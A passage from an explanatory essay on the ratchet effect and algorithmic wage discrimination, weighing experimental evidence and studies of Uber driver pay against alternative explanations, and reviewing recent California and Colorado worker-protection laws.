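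The experimenters announced the threshold and the cut in advance, so the experiment shows how people respond to a known penalty. It doesn't test whether they can work out what an employer will infer from their output, or whether an employer would cut their pay. In a 1998 experiment that Cardella and Depew describe, participants playing the employer seldom raised quotas after high output, and most workers did not try to hide their ability.

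Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, had participants play the workers and the firms. A worker with high or low ability chose high or low output, and the firm then decided how much to charge the worker for the job in the next period. Without competition, many high-ability workers chose low output to avoid a higher charge. Competition nearly eliminated this behaviour, whether firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs.

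In the two-job example, competition for workers can remove a low-cost worker's reason to hide their type. Suppose a rival platform will pay $28 for the large job in round two. The first platform then has to pay a known low-cost worker $28 as well, which leaves the worker with the same $12 they could have gained by hiding their type. Competition among workers for jobs also discourages holding back, because a worker who does so risks losing their place to one who doesn't.

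A platform can also avoid the problem by setting each worker's pay without using that worker's own choices. The Michigan scheme, for example, would update each investigator's exchange rates using only choices made in other offices.

### Does Uber fit pay to each driver?

Ride-hailing companies have far more detailed records than a factory foreman had, including which offers each driver accepts. A driver can hold back by refusing an offer. Suppose some drivers will do a trip for $8 and others need $14. The platform offers $8 next time to anyone who accepts and $14 to anyone who refuses. An $8 driver who accepts a first offer of $12 gains $4 now and nothing next time. If they refuse, they gain nothing now and $6 next time. In practice refusing is riskier, because the driver may wait a long time for another offer.

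Dubal (2023) argued in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* that companies use such records to pay people different hourly rates for similar work, perhaps as little as the software predicts each will accept. Dubal, a law professor, based the argument on several years of fieldwork with drivers who were organising for better conditions. Dubal describes the practice as moving price discrimination from consumers to workers in *The House Always Wins*, a summary of the article from the LPE Project.

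There is good evidence that pay varies between drivers, but much less that companies base it on what each driver will accept. WFDD (2023), a public radio station, carried a report on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room. They saw nearly identical jobs, but Uber offered one brother slightly more, and neither could tell why.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses much more data, covering 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. The Oxford-led team worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their records. Uber used to base pay on time and distance, less a fixed 25 per cent cut. In 2023 it switched to "dynamic" pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately.

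| | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per hour logged on, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

Of the 114 drivers with records for a full year both before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. It tended to take a larger share of expensive fares.

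Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. The drivers volunteered, so they may have been unhappier with Uber than most. An Uber spokesman had told the BBC that very high shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for years. The records partly support this, since Uber's mean share stayed at 25 per cent. But the reply doesn't cover how Uber prices offers to individual drivers.

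Two of the study's findings are relevant to that question, but neither settles it. Drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more offers than those whose pay fell. We might expect the opposite if Uber paid less to drivers who accept readily, but accepting more offers also reduces unpaid waiting. The study also found that a statistical model trained on 2023 trips, using more than 60 details of each trip, explained 89 per cent of the variation in 2024 pay. Most of the variation therefore seems to depend on the trip, although some of the rest could reflect personal pricing.

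Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' preferences and behaviour. This could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, or paying less to drivers who will accept less. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) calls algorithmic pay-setting "established in app-based work". That is true in that software sets the pay, but it can do so without using a driver's own record.

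The most direct test so far is Kala (2026), *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, a preliminary paper on American drivers. It compares markets before and after Uber moved from fixed rates to algorithmic pay in 2022, and finds that pay per trip fell and varied more between drivers. Pay fell most for drivers who refuse few offers, as one would expect if Uber used refusals to learn which drivers would work for less.

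Another possible explanation is that the same reform let drivers see the fare before accepting a trip, which they couldn't do before. Suppose Uber offers everyone the same mix of trips, half paying $8 and half paying $12. When drivers can't see the fare, they all average $10 per trip. Once they can, a driver who refuses half of the $8 trips averages $10.67, while one who accepts everything still averages $10. Drivers who refuse few offers would then earn less per trip, even though Uber treats everyone alike.

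To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare offers to different drivers for the same trip at the same moment, including refused offers. The dates of the pricing changes are also uncertain. *FairFare* (2025), a project that collects drivers' trip data, notes that Uber doesn't publish when or where it changes its pricing models.

### Better matching and lost rent

If a platform learned every worker's type, some of its gain would come from better matching and some would come at workers' expense. In a single round of the two-job example, the platform gains $5 per worker, but only $1 of that comes from better matching. The other $4 is information rent that low-cost workers lose.

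If three-quarters of the workers have low costs, however, the platform drops high-cost workers unless it can identify them. Knowing every worker's type lets it bring them back and earn $4.50 more per worker. Low-cost workers have no rent to lose, so nobody is worse off, but no worker gains either.

Studies of Uber disagree about whether matching has improved. Kala finds that algorithmic pay reduced both drivers' waiting time and passengers' fares in the United States, and argues that banning it could therefore make the market less efficient. Binns and colleagues find that drivers in Britain waited longer and passengers paid more after algorithmic pay was introduced, but they do not isolate its effect.

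### What the law covers

American law allows individualised pay as long as it doesn't violate minimum-wage or anti-discrimination rules, according to Fordham Law News's report of Dubal's analysis. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout thinks courts might eventually treat some of these tactics as unfair trade practices, but knew of no case in which a court had done so.

Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* points out that even if drivers were employees, companies could still personalise their pay above a low minimum wage. It also discusses whether a ban should cover all digital bonuses or allow those that a company offers consistently to all its workers. The second version would still permit a menu, since every worker could choose from the same options.

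Recent laws have concentrated on other uses of workplace software. On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four bills that Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes:

- SB 947 stops employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people.
- SB 951 adds information about AI to the notices that employers must give before mass layoffs.
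- AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers emotions or collects data on the nervous system.
- AB 1331 generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

None of these provisions deals with individualised pay. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the package a breakthrough, but said there was "much more to be done" (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). A 2024 Colorado law requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. This helps drivers choose between offers, but it doesn't stop a company from offering different drivers different amounts.

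A rule against basing a worker's pay on that worker's own record would give platforms the commitment they lack. In the two-round example, the platform would earn $40 under such a rule. That is $1.50 more than its best alternative in the table if workers look ahead, but $5 less than it could earn if they don't. Low-cost workers would gain $16 under the rule, compared with $18 without it if they look ahead and $8 if they don't.

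The case for a ban therefore depends partly on how well drivers can anticipate what a company will learn from them. In the envelope experiment, 29 per cent of participants facing an individual cut exceeded the limit even though they knew exactly what it was. Drivers don't know Uber's formula, so they would probably find it harder to protect their future pay.
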